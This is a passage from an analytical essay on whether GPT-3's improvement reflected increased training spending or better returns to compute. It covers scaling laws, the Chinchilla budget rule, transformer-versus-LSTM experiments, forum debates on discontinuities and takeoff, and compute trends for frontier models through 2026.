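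All of this could have improved GPT-3 independently of its size. The smaller versions help to separate the two effects, because OpenAI trained them on the same text with the same design. The version with 1.3 billion parameters is close to GPT-2's size and had a loss of about 2.2. The full model used 132 times as much compute and had a loss of about 1.80, which is 18 percent lower. The scaling laws predict a fall of 21 or 22 percent for that increase, so the full model achieved nearly all the predicted improvement. The new recipe can't explain this gain, because both models used it.

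The recipe could still explain part of the difference between GPT-2 and the small GPT-3. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites a large comparison of training texts in which most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another in compute efficiency. If GPT-3's text was three times as efficient as GPT-2's, a generous assumption, the change was worth a threefold increase in compute, while actual compute increased 116-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the better text would then account for about a fifth of the combined gain. It would matter much more on particular tests, such as translation from French, because GPT-2's training text contained very little French.

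*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fits a scaling law to results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. In this law, each parameter and training token becomes more effective over time. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The paper then divides the improvement between pairs of models into shares for scale and for better methods. Because each factor's share depends on which one is added first, it averages over all possible orders, a technique known as Shapley values.

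| Improvement between two models | Larger model | More data | Better methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 transformer to GPT-2 | 48.7% | 46.3% | 4.9% |
| 2018 transformer to GPT-3 | 56.8% | 35.9% | 7.2% |

By this estimate, scale explains about 93 percent of the progress from an early transformer language model to GPT-3. The estimate is indirect because the fitted law assumes that methods improve at a steady rate. It therefore assigns GPT-3 the typical progress of its time, whatever OpenAI changed. Ho and colleagues say that their approach can't reliably measure short periods or single innovations. If compute requirements halve every 8.4 months, fifteen months of typical progress would be worth a factor of about 3.4 in compute. This is close to the generous estimate for the training text, and also small compared with 116.

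They also tried versions of the law in which the exponents could differ or change over time, as a change in returns would require. These versions predicted held-out results about as well as the preferred one, but no better. The historical data are therefore no evidence of a change in returns, though they are too noisy to rule one out.

### A badly divided budget

OpenAI could have gotten more out of GPT-3's compute by training a smaller model on more text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, which revised the rule for dividing compute between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about five times larger and use only twice as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by the same factor, a little more than three.

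They described the loss with this formula, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the penalty for limited model size, and the third is the penalty for limited training text. A bigger model shrinks only the second term. If the amount of text hardly grows, the third term stays about the same, and eventually most of the money goes into reducing the smaller of the two penalties.

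"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (Hoffmann et al., 2022) is usually summarized as a rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter. GPT-3 had 1.7. With the same compute, the 20-to-1 rule gives a model of about 51 billion parameters trained on about a trillion tokens, so GPT-3 was more than three times too large and had less than a third of the text it needed. Even so, GPT-3 was smaller than OpenAI's own earlier rule implied. Taken literally, Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives well over 400 billion parameters for GPT-3's compute.

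Ho and colleagues calculate that switching to the newer rule cuts the compute needed for the largest models of their time by a factor of two to four. Gundlach and colleagues calculate a factor of 3.7 for a model trained with the compute typical of notable models in 2023. Neither group retrained GPT-3 to measure the saving. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, wasting half to three-quarters of the compute would raise the loss by 3 to 7 percent.

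GPT-3 ended up close to the curve despite wasting so much compute. The two rules for dividing the budget nearly agree at the small scales where Kaplan and colleagues ran their experiments, and diverge as compute grows. Kaplan and colleagues extrapolated their straight line to a scale where their own rule no longer worked as well. An error of a few percent in the loss is about the size of GPT-3's apparent shortfall, but the match could be a coincidence, because the reconstruction is uncertain and the training text changed.

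Later researchers traced the mistake to the setup of the January experiments, which used small models, left the vocabulary table out of the count, and kept the warm-up (an early stretch of training with smaller adjustments) the same length for every model. Barkeshli and colleagues reproduced most of the disagreement with two-layer networks by changing only whether they counted the vocabulary table.

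By the 20-to-1 rule, GPT-2 was too small for its compute, which would have suited a model of nearly 5 billion parameters, about three times its actual size. GPT-3 was too large by about the same factor. A better division of the compute budget between parameters and data would have improved both models, so the division can't explain much of the difference between them.

### A gain from 2017 that grew with scale

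The more important change in method may have been the transformer, introduced three years before GPT-3. Before 2017 the best language models were mostly LSTMs, which read text one token at a time and carry forward a summary of it, whereas a transformer can look back at the earlier text directly. Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs did as well as transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but fell behind on later ones, where there was more earlier text to summarize.

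Gundlach and colleagues tested whether this advantage stays the same as compute grows by training LSTMs and transformers of several sizes on the same text and measuring how much more compute the LSTM needed to reach a given loss. After they subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach 3.4 and 29 times as much to reach 2.5, so the transformer's lead grew as the target loss fell. The extrapolated lead is about 77-fold at the compute of 2017's notable models and 352-fold at 2023 levels, even for transformers trained by Kaplan and colleagues' inefficient rule.

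They ran the same comparison between a modern transformer and an older version without four improvements made since 2017, such as better ways of encoding a token's position. The modern one was better by the same factor at every size, so its curve was lower but had the same slope. The move from LSTMs to transformers, by contrast, appears to have changed the slope.

Gundlach and colleagues' transformers had an exponent of 0.093 for the reducible loss, and the widening gap between the two thresholds implies an exponent of about 0.067 for the LSTMs. By a rough calculation, GPT-3's 116-fold increase in compute would lower the reducible loss by 36 percent in a transformer but only 27 percent in an LSTM, and the transformer's lead would grow about sixfold.

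The transformers in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters, about 6,000 times fewer than GPT-3, so a small error in either exponent becomes a large one when the results are extrapolated to GPT-3's size. LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and have hardly tried with LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap.

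Ho and colleagues used historical data to estimate a much smaller advantage for the transformer, 7.2-fold, with a 95 percent interval from 3.3 to 45.7. They found little difference in that advantage between larger and smaller budgets. But they assumed that a transformer lowers the reducible loss by the same proportion at every scale, so their analysis had little chance of detecting a lead that grows. The direct experiments are better evidence that the lead does grow, but its size at GPT-3's scale remains a guess.

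If the experiments are right, the returns to compute improved in 2017, when researchers changed the design of the network. The new design's lead was smaller at the budgets of the time than it later became, and researchers who tested it on small models would have seen even less of it. By spending more in 2020, OpenAI exploited an improvement that was already available to anyone willing to pay for a large enough model.

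How much of GPT-3's progress we credit to better methods depends on which model we compare it with. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of ever larger transformers can appear to gain 63 percent a year in efficiency when measured against an LSTM, and nothing when measured against an ordinary transformer. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so GPT-3 improved with added compute at the same rate, but it was trained with much more compute.

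## Objections to the spending explanation

OpenAI spent roughly a hundred times as much on training GPT-3 as on GPT-2, and the model's loss was close to the value extrapolated from smaller models. People who object to the spending explanation mostly accept both facts. Some think loss is the wrong measure. Others argue that nobody can separate spending from returns when developers spend because they expect returns, or that the cause hardly matters to people who have to deal with the result.

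### Whether loss is the right result to measure

In late 2021, readers of another written discussion between Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about GPT-3. Matthew Barnett, who wrote questions for the forecasting site Metaculus, posted a graph of language models' scores on Penn Treebank over time, which showed a visible dip at the end for GPT-3. Barnett called this a discontinuity but "not a very shocking one", since ordinary progress would have reached the same score in another year or two. He suggested that OpenAI had seen a chance to put a lot of compute into language models before anyone else did.

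That is close to GPT-3's lead in compute. Measured from GPT-2, GPT-3 came 0.8 years ahead of a trend of tenfold growth a year, or 2.2 years ahead of fourfold growth. If returns were constant, the lead in the result should be about as long as the lead in compute, whereas a jump in returns would have made it longer. The comparison is rough, because the Penn Treebank trend reflects better methods as well as more compute, and Barnett read his estimate off a graph.

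Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on machine learning, replied that GPT-3's score on Penn Treebank had nothing to do with its impact. He measured the score in bits per character, which is the loss per character in base-2 logarithms. He wrote that no one could tell from the number 0.80 that a model at that level is useful, while one at 0.90 is largely useless and one at 0.95 is a toy. Even with a perfectly straight trend line, he argued, a forecaster couldn't predict at what loss a model would be able to break into computers, at what size it would start to learn from examples in its prompt, or how much money the next 0.01 bits would be worth. He thought that even OpenAI's researchers, who may have had faith in scale, could not have said in 2015 that models would become interesting at around a billion parameters and much more so at around 100 billion.

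Gwern didn't claim that the returns to compute had changed as measured by loss. He thought GPT-3 mattered because it showed the trend lines continuing after many people had written them off. His complaint concerns the link between loss and ability. Let A be some ability, such as the share of sums a model gets right, and let T be the relation that turns loss into ability:

A = T(L) and L = R(C), so A = T(R(C))

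Loss can fall smoothly as training compute grows, while ability barely changes over much of that fall and then rises steeply. Steady progress in loss can therefore produce a sudden gain in ability. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while its rise from 66 to 200 transforms society.

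Three-digit addition is the clearest real example of an abrupt gain. The 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 got fewer than one in ten sums right, and the full model got 80.2 percent right. Some of that abruptness comes from the marking, because a sum with one wrong digit counts as wrong. If a model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right 46 percent of the time, independently of the others, it gets about 10 percent of whole answers right. At 93 percent per digit, it gets about 80 percent right. Accuracy per digit would still have had to double between the two models.

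A steep T made GPT-3's gain possible, but OpenAI's spending determined how much of it came at once. One participant in the discussion pointed out that abilities follow S-curves, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, while developers enlarge their models in separate jumps. A single jump can therefore take a model from the bottom of a curve to halfway up, which this participant thought had happened with arithmetic. If OpenAI trained the 13-billion-parameter version first, its last step multiplied compute by 14. A 50-billion-parameter model would probably have scored between that version and the full model, making the improvement look less sudden.

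The participants disagreed about how common such abilities are. One participant replied to Gwern that researchers usually extrapolate scores on the tasks they care about, not just perplexity, and that the graphs of individual tasks in the GPT-3 paper also show trends continuing where pessimists had expected them to break. Barnett cited Google's paper on its chatbot Meena, in which the model's perplexity had a nearly linear relation to a score for how sensible and specific its answers were. He admitted that arithmetic might be an exception, but expected exceptions to be harder to find than smooth cases. Gwern thought that scores on individual tasks were wildly jumpy, and that loss is smooth only because it averages hundreds or thousands of small breakthroughs.

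These views conflict less than they seem to. When Finnveden plotted GPT-3's scores against loss, most categories of test improved in fairly straight lines, with arithmetic and word unscrambling among the exceptions. But most of his categories combined several tests, and an average can rise steadily even when scores on individual tests jump, so a forecaster can learn little about one particular ability from a smooth average.

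Revenue raises the same difficulty. A language model earns nothing until it is good enough to sell, and another participant argued that nobody could have used the Penn Treebank trend to work out what score that would take. Barnett answered that every new product goes from no revenue to some revenue. He expected revenue to grow fairly continuously after that, and didn't think the first revenue was strong evidence about whether AI was an unusual technology.

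He also challenged anyone who expected sharp breaks to name something measurable, predict a discontinuity in it and propose a bet. Yudkowsky found this hard because the important milestones are qualitative. A milestone such as GPT-3 becoming useful through prompting alone is much easier to identify afterwards than beforehand. Christiano was willing to use trends to predict benchmarks, revenue or the jobs that AI would do, and said GPT-3 was much closer to his expectations than to Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky replied that Christiano should have said so before GPT-3 came out, and credited Dario Amodei with having done that. Neither camp did especially well at forecasting, since Barnett couldn't point to anyone who had predicted in 2018 what models of these sizes would be able to do, and the people who expected breaks had trouble naming the next one.

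Yudkowsky and Christiano put numbers on one disagreement, about whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano settled on a probability of 8 percent and Yudkowsky on at least 16 percent. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard. Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but the result is only mild evidence for his view because the forecasts differed by a factor of two.

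The early gold medal is even weaker evidence about spending and returns. Yudkowsky had worried that Christiano could explain away an early win by saying that little money had gone into theorem proving, so a jump from 700 million parameters to 70 billion would naturally bring large gains. Christiano did think that a few orders of magnitude more spending could bring huge progress, but he didn't expect it to be enough for a gold medal so soon. Yudkowsky's worry is fair, because anyone can explain a surprising result afterwards by pointing to a bigger budget. The spending explanation is stronger for GPT-3 because Kaplan and colleagues published their curve four months before the model appeared, and the model's loss could have missed the prediction.

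One reader compared the loss curve to the falling price of transistors. People who knew how cheap transistors would become still couldn't predict when the iPhone would arrive, but they had good reason to expect more surprises like it. The comparison seems about right here. The loss curve is good evidence that OpenAI got the usual return on its compute, but it is little help in predicting which abilities GPT-3 would gain.

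### Spending depends on expected returns

One weakness of treating a training budget as a cause in its own right is that developers set budgets based on what they expect to get for the money. Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling law months before GPT-3, and OpenAI used it to help choose the model's size. Perhaps the returns came first and OpenAI's spending was just a reaction to them, much as the Manhattan Project was a reaction to the discovery that a nuclear bomb was possible.

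Developers react to the returns they expect, and expectations can change while actual returns stay the same. Imagine two developers in early 2020 who can both afford 20 times the compute of Microsoft's Turing-NLG, which is about what GPT-3 used. One believes that loss will keep falling in proportion to compute^(−0.05). Since 20^(−0.05) is 0.86, this developer expects a 14 percent lower loss and may well decide that the reduction is worth several million dollars. The other believes the curve has flattened, expects almost no improvement and doesn't spend the money. If the second developer becomes convinced that loss will keep falling, its spending will jump even though the true curve hasn't changed.

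A jump in returns would have changed the curve relating performance to training compute, but GPT-3 landed close to the earlier curve. The transformer may well have improved returns, but it was introduced in 2017, so it can't explain why the spending came in 2020.

The scaling law can't fully explain the timing either. OpenAI had already reorganized in 2019 to raise money for computing, so some people there evidently believed in scale before anyone had published the measurements. The law may have had more influence on the decision to put so much compute into a single model, and on the model's size.

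Other companies could have made the same bet. Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) argues that Google Brain and DeepMind, Google's two AI laboratories at the time, had the hardware, budgets and people, but did not believe in scaling the way OpenAI's leaders did. The hypothesis is that once researchers find a design that scales, simply making the network larger and training it on more data will produce more sophisticated abilities. Gwern thought Google Brain was too focused on practical, short-term work to pursue this. When it built very large sparse models, it mostly hoped to use them in products such as Google Translate.

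In Gwern's account, DeepMind held a weaker version of the scaling hypothesis. It thought that general intelligence would require finding the right algorithms one at a time, roughly imitating the parts of a mammal's brain, and that each could then be scaled up. It was willing to use a lot of compute on a design that had already solved a hard problem, such as AlphaZero, but saw no reason to invest heavily in predicting text. OpenAI had less money and a smaller staff, and it committed them to an idea that most of the field dismissed. Gwern quotes Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that once the data and the compute were there, the missing piece was "conviction".

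Doubt wasn't unreasonable at the time. Gwern himself had thought that results from models such as Megatron-LM, T5, Meena and Turing-NLG suggested the curves were starting to bend, and that further scaling might be hard to justify by about 100 billion parameters, so GPT-3 surprised him. OpenAI had better evidence than outsiders because it had run the scaling experiments, but even Kaplan and colleagues expected their law to fail somewhere near GPT-3's compute.

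*The Scaling Hypothesis* probably overstates the role of conviction. Gwern suggests that even older recurrent networks, such as LSTMs, would have worked with enough compute and data. If the transformer's growing advantage in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues extends to large models, an LSTM might have needed a hundred times GPT-3's compute or more to match it. That would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and very few people had enough conviction to spend that much.

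Gwern was also an outsider, judging the laboratories by what they published and by the disdain for scaling he saw on Twitter. Google's Meena and DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero had both come close to GPT-3's compute before GPT-3, which complicates his story. The laboratories' parent company was therefore willing to fund training runs of roughly this size. The disagreement must have been about whether one enormous text predictor was a sensible use of the money, rather than a general reluctance to spend.

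In 2020 Gwern thought it unlikely that many organizations would change their research philosophy because of GPT-3. Two years later he said that DeepMind and Google Brain had both moved enormously towards scaling, DeepMind fairly quickly and Google Brain perhaps more slowly, and he pointed to their large language models Chinchilla and PaLM. His prediction was wrong, but the shift supports his view that the laboratories' beliefs had been holding them back. GPT-3 had shown everyone else that scaling worked, which OpenAI had to gamble on. Gwern quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener making a similar point about the atomic bomb, that the most valuable secret was that it could be built.

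Forecasters therefore can't treat spending as an independent trend, because it depends on what developers believe, and a persuasive result can change those beliefs quickly. Developers also choose to enlarge designs whose small versions improve predictably, and they rarely fund giant versions of designs that have stalled. This selection is part of the reason large models will tend to perform close to predictions, so GPT-3's success doesn't show that any network would have repaid the same investment.

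### A jump in spending can surprise people too

For anyone outside OpenAI, the cause may matter less than the result. This point came up in 2020 in the comments on Nuño Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities*. Sempere had taken 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, to avoid selecting them for their jumps, and judged after some quick reading that 12 of them had a big discontinuity. He reduced this to about 4 in 50 to allow for AI Impacts' stricter standard. He raised the probability for AI to around 30 percent, giving as a possible reason that GPT-3 "was maybe a discontinuity for language models".

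A commenter objected that OpenAI had found a scaling law, tested whether it would keep holding, and found that it did, which made GPT-3 an almost central example of continuous progress. Someone answered that OpenAI had still spent more money and built a much larger model than other groups, sooner than expected. The objector replied that any discontinuity must then be in the investment, which differs from a discontinuity in the technology because people can model investment and see that a big jump is unlikely.

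To support this, the objector imagined an extreme case in which the United States had been running a Manhattan Project for AI for five years and finished it tomorrow. The project would cost around $1 trillion, or 10,000 times the roughly $100 million cost of projects at the time. At the growth rate in OpenAI's *AI and Compute*, that increase would take slightly under four years. AI Impacts regards jumps of more than about ten years as rare, so even this project would fall well short of the group's threshold.

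The arithmetic is right, but OpenAI's trend had already stalled when the objector used it. Other trends give longer leads.

| Trend in training compute | Years of growth in a 10,000-fold jump |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2018 trend, doubling every 3.4 months | 3.8 |
| Epoch AI's frontier models up to GPT-3, 6.9-fold a year | 4.8 |
| Fivefold a year | 5.7 |
| Sevilla and colleagues' large-scale models, doubling every 9.9 months | 11.0 |

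On the slowest of these trends, the trillion-dollar project would be a moderate discontinuity. The objector also compared a rise in dollars with a trend in compute, which grows faster than spending because hardware gets cheaper. If compute grows fivefold a year and each dollar buys 1.38 times as much compute as the year before, spending grows only about 3.6-fold a year, and a 10,000-fold rise in spending is about seven years ahead of the trend. Even four years would be enough to surprise people. A 10,000-fold rise is nearly two steps of the size between GPT-2 and GPT-3, with no model in between.

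Another commenter pointed out that several of the discontinuities AI Impacts had found also came from investment. Grace names it as a possible cause in two of her ten large, robust cases. The commenter thought that Ajeya Cotra's report on when advanced AI might arrive mostly assumed there would be no such jump, and didn't remember her checking whether any major player might be running a secret Manhattan Project. They also thought the discussion made discontinuities sound rarer than they are, because a jump in any strategically important ability counts, and a model could be on trend in perplexity and still jump in reasoning, common sense or writing code. The objector agreed that the argument from scaling laws didn't cover those abilities, and had only wanted to keep jumps in investment separate from jumps in technology. The other commenter accepted that.

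Both of them doubted that GPT-3 was a jump even in investment, and one said it merely continued the trend of the earlier GPT models. They are partly right, since GPT-2 had more than ten times the parameters and training data of the first GPT. If it went through the data a similar number of times, it used a hundred times as much compute, and GPT-3's step was normal for the series. But two steps are a very short trend, and this trend started from a tiny model and grew much faster than the field usually does. The doubters have a better case if GPT-3 is compared with the largest training runs anywhere, since Meena was already close.

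Investment is also harder to model than the objector suggested. After July 2019, an outsider could have treated Microsoft's $1 billion investment as a rough ceiling on the cost of OpenAI's next training run. GPT-2's final run had cost about $43,000, so that ceiling allowed spending to grow about 23,000-fold. Spending actually grew roughly a hundredfold, which was within the ceiling but so far below it that the ceiling was nearly useless as a forecast.

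Another commenter on Sempere's post thought the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress was almost useless for judging risks from AI, because someone with enough hindsight and enough variables can make anything look smooth. The commenter preferred to ask whether the effects were sudden for other large groups and their ability to make decisions, and wondered whether progress in big ships had looked continuous to the Aztecs. Sempere replied that he had counted radar as a discontinuity even though it improved smoothly. Engineers improved it in several steps during the Second World War, but so fast that German submarines became much less effective.

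By that standard GPT-3 was a mild case. Researchers showed remarkably little interest when it appeared, according to Gwern, and competitors had time to read the paper and decide what to do. A much larger jump in spending could be different, as Christiano accepted in his discussion with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had asked him to suppose that Go programs improved so sharply because DeepMind greatly increased spending on them. He expected Christiano to say that this couldn't happen with advanced AI, because competing companies would already be spending all they could afford.

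Christiano did think it was easier to improve something on which people had spent little. He said that jumps like AlphaGo's happen when a large laboratory takes over from individual programmers, and that even those jumps amount to only a few years of progress. But he said his view would become more like Yudkowsky's if the world went from having spent $100 billion on research in total to spending $1 trillion in a single year. GPT-3's final training run cost a few million dollars, far less than that.

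## Whether the step was repeated after GPT-3

Two months after the GPT-3 paper appeared, the researcher Andy Jones argued that a much larger jump would soon follow. He estimated that GPT-3 cost $5 million for computing and perhaps another $10 million for staff. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on buildings and equipment, so they could easily afford $1 billion for a model at 100 times the scale. Jones expected GPT-3 to prompt such projects at Google, Facebook and similar companies within months.

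By the central estimates in Epoch AI's list of the largest models, the first to use more than 100 times GPT-3's training compute was Google's Gemini Ultra, in December 2023, three and a half years after GPT-3.

### Why a hundredfold took years

Jones called the situation an overhang, meaning that developers had for some time been able to build a far more powerful system but hadn't done so because nobody realized it was possible. He also listed what might hold them back, and some of his worries turned out to be unfounded.

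Kaplan and colleagues expected their scaling law to fail at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, only about three times GPT-3's compute. Jones suspected that he was misunderstanding something. GPT-4 later used about 240,000 petaflop/s-days and was a much better model than GPT-3. Text was another possible limit. Jones calculated that a run with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute would need 10 trillion tokens, and thought that somebody could collect that many. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on 15.6 trillion tokens in 2024, according to *Compute-intensive models*, a table drawn from Epoch AI's database.

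Chips were a more serious obstacle. By Jones's figures, GPT-3 used $5 million worth of V100s for a year, about 1 percent of what NVIDIA sold to data centers in a quarter. A project 100 times larger would have needed about a full quarter's sales, and he thought several at once could exhaust the supply, which would be hard to increase within months. Connecting hundreds of thousands of chips would also require different methods from connecting 500, and he doubted that engineers could test them in so short a time. OpenAI later used about 25,000 of NVIDIA's newer A100 chips for GPT-4. Nobody has shown whether the hardware or the disbelief Gwern described did more to delay the larger runs.

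Jones was closer on price than on timing. He estimated that a petaflop/s-day would cost $1,000 on V100s, with a lower limit of $25 if developers could use cheap consumer graphics cards efficiently. Cottier and colleagues put the amortized cost of GPT-4's final run at $40 million including energy, or about $165 per petaflop/s-day. That is much less than the $1 billion Jones had in mind, but the hardware cost nearly that much to buy, at about $800 million.

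Carl Shulman made a more cautious forecast in a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky. He predicted that the use of AI chips would keep growing at enormous rates and that the chips would be worth what buyers paid for them. He expected spending on model size to keep rising too, though more slowly than when a model cost less than $1 million. Yudkowsky also found continued growth in chip use fairly plausible, partly because it was arguably already happening.

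Shulman was right about OpenAI. Its spending on a final training run rose roughly a hundredfold in the fifteen months between GPT-2 and GPT-3, a rate of 40-fold a year. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the amortized cost rose from about $1.8 million to $40 million, a rate of threefold a year.

The field as a whole shows less sign of a slowdown, because its spending had never grown as fast as OpenAI's did in 2019 and 2020. Cottier and colleagues fitted a trend to 41 models, each among the ten largest at release. The amortized cost of a training run grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 (90 percent interval 2.0 to 2.9), and costs based on rental prices grew at nearly the same rate. At 2.4-fold a year, a hundredfold rise takes more than five years.

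### The record in compute

The table lists the largest training runs since GPT-3 that have estimates, along with OpenAI's later models. Growth is the average yearly rate since GPT-3.

| Model | Developer and date | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI, May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1 | |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 67 | 4.4-fold |
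| Gemini Ultra | Google, December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 160 | 4.1-fold |
| Grok-3 | xAI, February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 1,500 | 4.6-fold |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI, February 2025 | 0.6 to 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 200 to 670 | 3.1- to 3.9-fold |
| Grok 4 | xAI, July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1,600 | 4.2-fold |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI, August 2025 | probably less than GPT-4.5 | | |

OpenAI made another step of nearly the same size from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but it took 34 months instead of 15. From GPT-2 to GPT-3, training compute grew at a rate of 45-fold a year. If OpenAI had kept that up, GPT-4 would have used about 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly 700 times what it did use.

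Most of these numbers are rough. OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4's compute. *Compute-intensive models* gives a 90 percent interval of 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies that training compute grew between 3.2-fold and 5.7-fold a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The estimate for Grok-3 is firmer because it rests on a known cluster of 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips and on statements by its developer, xAI. Epoch AI inferred the low figure for GPT-4.5 from the model's test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The high figure assumes that GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute.

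Epoch AI tested whether someone extrapolating from GPT-3 could have predicted the training compute of later models. Fourfold growth a year gives 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4's release date and 4 × 10²⁵ for Gemini Ultra's, while fivefold growth gives 3 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵. The estimates for the actual models, 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵, fall between the two forecasts for each. However, Epoch AI had fitted the growth rates to data that included those models, which made the test easier. Using only data from before GPT-3, the two candidate rates of 3.2-fold and 6.9-fold a year would have given a range of 8 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4. The estimate for GPT-4 is close to the middle of that wide range on a logarithmic scale.

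These forecasts started from GPT-3 itself. A forecaster who thought GPT-3 was a fluke might have started from a lower level, or expected a pause while the trend caught up. AlphaGo Zero's record had lasted for years, for example, and nobody built a longer ship than the Great Eastern for four decades. But after GPT-3, other developers continued from the new level. Epoch AI notes that the record-setting models of the next few years, including Google's PaLM and a joint model by Microsoft and NVIDIA, were also close to the extrapolated line.

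There is little to put in such a table for 2026. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP has no entries from that year, and a summary it had updated by the summer of 2026 still gives Grok 4 as the largest known training run. If the largest runs had kept growing fivefold a year, one of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP would have been due by September 2026. Such a run may exist, since developers can train models without revealing the compute used. The forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* guesses 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5 and possibly OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as well. That would mean roughly fourfold growth a year since GPT-3, but neither developer has disclosed its model's compute.

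### Why GPT-5 was smaller

Before GPT-5, each numbered GPT model used very roughly 100 times as much training compute as its predecessor. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier.

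Developers train a modern language model in two stages. In pre-training the model learns to predict text, as GPT-3 did, and post-training then improves its answers. Until 2024 most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024 they found ways to make post-training much more productive. Epoch AI estimates that the new techniques let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could match an earlier one that took $200 million and $2 million. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate based on limited data, and it varies by test.

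That explains why OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with less compute, but applying the new post-training to a model of GPT-4.5's size would presumably have produced something better still. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Post-training needs many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a larger model, and problems that somebody has to write or collect. OpenAI was also losing to Anthropic at coding. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, once OpenAI had learned to do post-training at that scale.

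GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 by at least as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would predict, according to *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, by the pseudonymous writer tmychow. This counts against taking GPT-5 as a sign that scaling up, as GPT-3 did, had stopped bringing gains. The prediction was based on the eight text-only Llama 3 models that Meta released in 2024, which have between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. They came out within eight months, so they differ mainly in scale, and tmychow used them to estimate how test scores rise with pre-training compute.

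Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4.5's compute doesn't fit well with this. Based on GPT-4.5's scores, the estimate was only three times GPT-4's compute. If OpenAI really used ten times GPT-4's compute, GPT-4.5 did worse than the most efficient models of its day would have done with the same amount. But this discrepancy is within the method's margin of error. The method also can't test whether returns have changed, because it assumes the relation between compute and scores to estimate the compute. GPT-4.5 therefore gives no clear sign of a break in either direction.

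GPT-5 also shows that the final training run has become a poor measure of investment. Developing GPT-3 took perhaps twice the compute of its final run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, while training GPT-4.5 cost somewhat less than $500 million. The $9 billion covers many models and experiments, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but OpenAI was clearly still increasing its investment in the year its flagship model got smaller. Outsiders may soon be able to track this broader use of compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) announced estimates of how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and inference (running finished models).

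### What another hundredfold step would cost

Epoch AI puts the cost of training Grok 4 at around $500 million. A run with 100 times its compute would take 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP and cost $50 billion at the same price per operation. If the developer took fifteen months, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, cheaper hardware might lower the cost to about $33 billion. That is still more than three times what OpenAI was expected to spend on all its research and development compute in 2025.

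The hardware would be a bigger problem. The largest AI data center Epoch AI knows of, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100 chips and cost $35 billion. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers. At 35 percent utilization, this data center could repeat Grok 4's training in about 24 days, but a run 100 times larger would take six and a half years. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need about 24 such data centers, at a capital cost of more than $800 billion. Using 8-bit numbers could halve that cost, because the H100 handles them twice as fast.

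In 2020, GPT-3's final training run used well under 1 percent of the money OpenAI had just raised. Jones saw similar room to spend more on the next step, since a run 100 times larger would have cost $1 billion, or about 1 percent of what Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent each year on research and equipment. Developers have since used up most of that room, so nobody could now scale up a hundredfold simply by deciding to.

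A slower step is still possible. At fivefold growth a year, compute increases a hundredfold in just under three years. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives a guess of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for a 2028 model, which would be 40 times Grok 4's compute. If the cost trend found by Cottier and colleagues continues, a single training run would cost $1 billion by the start of 2027. But according to Epoch AI, longer training runs have supplied about a third of the increase in compute since 2018, and growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer and developers don't add chips faster.

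### Reinforcement learning as a second catch-up

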